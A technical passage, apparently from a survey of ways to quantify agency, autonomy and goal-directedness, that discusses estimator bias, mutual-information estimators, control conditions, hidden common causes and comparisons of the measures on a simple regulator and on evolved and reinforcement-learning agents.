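Conditioning on history multiplies the bias by the number of possible histories. Suppose a system and its surroundings each toss their own coin at every step, so the system's true autonomy $A_m$ is zero. With 1,000 samples, the estimated autonomy is about 0.02 bits when conditioning on the last five outcomes in the surroundings, and about 0.18 bits when conditioning on the last eight. With 20 outcomes there are about a million possible histories, so almost none occurs twice. Each history then seems to determine the system's next state by itself, and the estimate falls to about zero, even for a clock whose true autonomy is 1 bit.

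The estimate for the regulator has very little bias, but it varies by chance. After 1,000 steps, the 95% interval for the 0.531 bits that the regulator's sensor gathers is about 0.47 to 0.59. Other measures are more sensitive to chance. Garrabrant's measure of optimisation power is 3.98 bits for a sensor that errs one time in a thousand, but a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no errors, which makes the estimate infinite.

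Estimates of empowerment are also easy to inflate, because the calculation searches for the actions whose outcomes look most distinct. If we try each of 16 actions that have no effect on the outcome once and happen to see ten different outcomes, each action appears to determine its outcome. The estimated capacity is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, although the true capacity is zero. Trying many boundaries or goals and keeping the highest score inflates estimates in the same way. Researchers should repeat the whole search on shuffled records to see how high the best score can get by chance.

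### Continuous and high-dimensional data

Positions and temperatures don't come with a fixed list of values. We can sort them into bins, but wide bins lose information and narrow ones bring back the bias. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances between samples instead. For each sample, one finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, taking both variables into account. One then counts how many other samples lie within that distance on the first variable alone, $n_x$, and on the second alone, $n_y$. In nats, the estimate is

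$$\hat I = \psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle \psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets are an average over samples. If the variables are closely related, samples that are close on one variable are also close on the other, so the two counts are small and the estimate is high. Kraskov and colleagues found numerically that the estimate vanishes for independent variables, apart from chance variation.

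The method doesn't suit the regulator's bits, because hundreds of samples are identical and the distances between them are zero. It also needs too much data when there are many dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each coordinate has range $A$ and the smallest detail in the distribution has size $a$, then $K$ coordinates require far more than $(A/a)^K$ samples. With a ratio of only 4, ten coordinates require far more than a million. They say that traditional methods often fail in practice beyond about ten dimensions.

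Variational estimators train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of observations from mismatched ones, then convert its scores into an estimate of mutual information. They can handle images, but one popular version, InfoNCE, can't give an estimate above the logarithm of the number of samples in each training batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Another, SMILE, tends to overestimate when the true value is high. When Abdelaleem and colleagues passed both variables through random neural networks, every estimator they tested underestimated the mutual information.

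A ceiling is especially harmful when a measure is the difference between two estimates, as autonomy often is. Suppose the system and its surroundings together carry 10 bits about the system's next state, and the surroundings alone carry 8, so the system's autonomy is 2 bits. An estimator with a ceiling of 7 bits would give about 7 for both, making the estimated autonomy about 0.

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping the network's training early, repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes, and checking whether it drifts with sample size. If it doesn't, they extrapolate to unlimited data and report an interval. On synthetic data with 500 observed dimensions, the method worked with as few as 256 samples, provided that only a few underlying dimensions linked the variables.

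No estimator of mutual information works best on all data. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) constructed test distributions with known mutual information, some with long tails or sparse interactions. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to images and compared nearest-neighbour and variational estimators with generative ones, which model the data's distribution. Each of the three kinds beat the others in some settings. Foresti and colleagues also point out that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information, so a strong relationship can be harder to measure than a weak one.

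### Controls

A random policy controls the same body and has the same possible actions as the system, but it selects actions without using sensor readings. It should score zero on any measure of how well a system uses its readings or pursues a goal. For a fair comparison, the random actions should resemble the real ones in everything except their cause. *From Prediction to Self* matches the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the original actions. A random policy needn't lower a system's empowerment, since empowerment depends only on what the system could do.

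Comparison with a passive object, such as a stone left in the same place for the same time, shows whether a measure rewards mere persistence. A third control is the system itself with its sensor cut off from the environment. Unplugging the sensor may stop the system altogether, so it is better to replay readings from another run. The regulator's success rate then falls from 90% to 50%. The regulator that computes its disturbances from a stored seed would be unaffected, so a system whose performance doesn't change under this control may be relying on memory rather than lacking a goal.

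The fourth control is a known agent, or at least a device built to have a known score. If an estimator gives almost zero for a regulator whose sensor gathers 0.531 bits, a score of zero from the same estimator is very weak evidence about an unknown system.

### Hidden common causes

None of these corrections removes a false impression of agency that comes from a hidden common cause. Suppose someone in another room tosses a coin at every step. A flag copies each toss one step later, and a light copies it two steps later. The light repeats what the flag did one step earlier, so the transfer entropy from flag to light is 1 bit, and the flag appears to control the light. Shuffling won't expose the mistake, because the correlation is real, and more data will only make the false conclusion look more certain.

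If the record includes the coin, we can condition on it, and the flag's apparent influence disappears. If it doesn't, the columns for the flag and the light are the same as they would be if the flag controlled the light, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. We then have to move the flag ourselves, at moments chosen by another coin. If the flag had no influence, the chance of the light following it on all of 20 such trials would be about one in a million.

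Intervention is also necessary when the common cause is recorded but never varies independently of the supposed agent, as with the regulator whose sensor is perfect. Albantakis notes that when a system and its environment influence each other, observation alone may also fail to show which of them a correlation comes from. Causal measures can resolve this, but they require knowing how the system responds in every state, including states it never enters on its own.

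### Agency gain

*From Prediction to Self* proposes a measure that avoids estimating probability distributions. It trains two predictors of the system's next observation, one that knows the system's latest action and one that doesn't. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{Err}_{\text{world}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{self}}.$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Err}_{\text{world}}$ gives the "prediction gap", the share of the error that knowing the action removes. In the experiments, a small recurrent neural network observed four noisy waves and could add its action to one of them. The prediction gap was 80.7% with a trained policy and 98.8% with random actions.

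Agency gain therefore measures how much varying the action changes what the system observes, whether or not the variation serves a purpose. If the action never changes, both predictors can account for its effect, and the gain is zero. When the network was trained to increase its own agency gain directly, its actions became almost constant, and the gap averaged $-4.9\%$ over five training runs.

The regulator shows the same pattern. If both predictors are given the disturbance, the regulator's agency gain is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for random action and 0 for a regulator with a perfect sensor. The regulator's gain falls to 0 if the predictors are also given the sensor reading, because the action can be predicted from the reading.

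The paper adds a "spike test", which replaces the action with zero in the first predictor's input while the real action still affects the world. The predictor's error rose 17-fold for the trained policy but not for the untrained one, whose actions were already close to zero. The test shows that the predictor relies on the action, but not that the action affects the world, since a predictor of the light in the other example would rely on the flag just as heavily. A large spike can also be misleading, as with one of the constant-action policies, where the error rose about 140-fold because the predictor had treated the constant as part of the background.

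The paper's comparison table lists features and reports no measurements. According to the table, agency gain needs no density estimation, can be optimised by gradient methods and separates the system's effects from the world's, whereas empowerment, curiosity and free energy each lack at least one of these features. Gradient optimisation is a doubtful advantage, given what happened when the network optimised agency gain. The paper also says agency gain approximates conditional mutual information for normally distributed data. However, conditional mutual information depends on the ratio of the errors, while agency gain depends on their difference. If we measure the observations in units half as large, agency gain quadruples but the information stays the same. The prediction gap doesn't depend on the units, and for a single normally distributed observation, a gap of 80.7% corresponds to about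 1.19 bits.

### Comparisons on evolved and trained agents

Albantakis compared measures of autonomy on agents whose wiring was completely known, small networks with at most four internal units. The agents evolved to follow a path marked with signs for left and right turns. In the easiest task, the signs always had the same meaning. In the two harder tasks, which used two and four signs, the meanings changed between trials, so remembering them was useful. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task, took one agent from each final generation, and analysed the 97 that completed every path. These agents were similarly successful but had very different wiring.

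The table gives some of the correlations between measures. Effective information is a causal version of $A^*$, computed by setting the system to every possible state equally often.

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| $A^*$ and the entropy of the system's states | 0.99 |
| $A^*$ and $A_m$ | 0.85 |
| $A_m$ and its causal version | 0.70 |
| $A^*$ and effective information | 0.78 |
| Causal version of $A_m$ and effective information | 0.93 |
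| Informational closure and integrated information $\Phi$ | no clear correlation |
| Share of an action's direct causes that lie in internal units, and any other autonomy measure | none |

The first correlation is so high because the agents had no randomness and $A^*$ therefore mostly reflected how many different states they used. The second correlation, between $A_m$ and $A^*$, must come largely from differences between the tasks, because $A_m$ was close to zero for agents in the easiest task and close to 1 bit in the other two, with little variation within each task. The extra bit was probably the remembered meaning of a sign, which came from the environment and might disappear if one conditioned on a longer history.

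Among agents doing the same task, the causal version of $A_m$ varied much more than the observed version, so it revealed differences in wiring that the observed version missed. Anyone who thinks that only behaviour at the boundary matters would consider this sensitivity to wiring a defect. The comparison can't settle whether it is one, because Albantakis had no independent ranking of the agents by autonomy. Agreement between two measures shows that they respond to similar features, but it doesn't show that either measures agency.

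*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) tracked $A_0$, $A^*$ and non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) while agents learned. In one task, an agent on a $5\times5$ grid collected food that appeared in the corners. As the agent learned, NTIC rose but the autonomy measures fell. When the best strategy was always to go after the food, the trained agent's unique information about its own next state was zero, because the food's position determined where the agent went next.

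These results depended on the frame. Ingel and colleagues defined the agent's state as the corners it was heading for, because using its location had given results that were hard to interpret. Starting the agent and food in random states instead of fixed ones also changed the scores considerably during the first half of training.

In the second task, agents had to repeat a pattern of three symbols that was sometimes hidden. When the pattern was hidden more than half the time, $A_0$ made up most of the information about the agent's next memory state. Ingel and colleagues then gave the agents false observations one time in five. Among agents trained with a mostly hidden pattern, those with more unique information in their memory tended to cope better. This evidence is useful because it compares a score with how well the agents coped, rather than with another score. The researchers also tried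 replacing the pattern with a new one, but found no interesting relationship between the agents' responses and the scores. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and repeated the old one when they couldn't.

The absolute values in this task may be inaccurate. Ingel and colleagues used plug-in estimates from 600 steps, with the memory sorted into 15 bins and the environment in one of six states. If all the combinations occurred and the memory states were unrelated, the bias formula would give an error of 1.4 bits for $A_0$. The trained networks probably visited far fewer combinations, but determining the size of the error would require shuffled records.

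### The regulator's scores side by side

Both comparisons concern measures of autonomy. The one-bit regulator allows a wider comparison, but it is a much simpler system. The table assumes a fair random disturbance and a sensor that errs one time in ten. It counts $X=0$ as success and uses random action as the baseline. Scores are in bits unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Regulator | Rewired regulator | Random action | Against the requirements |
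|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between disturbance and action | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | Easy to compute, but not causal |
| Information flow from action to result | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 | Causal, but zero for a perfect regulator |
| Entropy removed from the result | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | Comes in degrees, but ignores which result is better |
| Autonomy, $A^*$ or $A_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Needs no goal, but high for a marked stone |
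| Integrated information, $\Phi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Causal, but depends on internal wiring |
| Empowerment, disturbance known | 1 | 1 | 1 | Causal, but needs a list of possible actions |
| Bi-predictability (a ratio) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.33 | Easy to compute, but ranks clear cases wrongly |
| Agency gain, disturbance known (squared error) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | Easy to compute, but changes with the units |
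| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Unaffected by utility units, but needs a labelled agent |
| Garrabrant's optimisation power | 0.737 | −0.531 | 0 | Ranks these devices correctly, but has no upper limit |
| Gain in utility as a share of its range | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | Meets the formal axioms, but needs a known goal |
| Amount of semantic information | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | Causal, but spare copies can hide it |
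| Value of that information (success rate) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | Causal, but needs a viability function |
| Signed goal-directedness (MEG) | 1 | −1 | 0 | Comes in degrees, but rises with unused actions |
| Probability of being an agent rather than a device, after 100 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | Considers simple mechanisms, but depends on how we describe them |

The last row assumes that the random device happens to choose each action equally often after each reading. As with the regulator, the agent model does better only because it has fewer unknown quantities.

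The scores differ because the measures quantify different properties. Giving the regulator a perfect sensor reduces the information flow from its action to zero but raises the entropy it removes to 1 bit. Its goal-directedness stays at 1 bit, and Garrabrant's score becomes infinite. All four results are correct, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### Choosing a measure

A blanket search or Biehl's local integration is the best place to start when looking for candidate agents in an unlabelled record. Neither can establish that a candidate is an agent. If interventions are possible, Kenton and colleagues' test can then check whether the candidate would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences.

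When a candidate's boundary is known, the causal version of $A^*$ measures how far the candidate determines its own next state. A stone is the essential control for this measurement. Empowerment is suited to comparing what different bodies or situations allow a system to do. Comparing the entropy a system removes with the information it gathers measures how well it uses its sensors to make its surroundings predictable. Agency gain is an easy first check of whether actions help to predict a particular observation, but it is not suitable for ranking agents.

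When the goal is known, the gain in expected utility is the clearest measure of success, and Garrabrant's measure also shows how much disturbance that success required. Semantic information is better for testing whether a system's survival depends on the information it has. When the goal is unknown, MEG finds the goal that best predicts the system's actions, and a comparison with simple devices can show whether a mechanism would predict them just as well.
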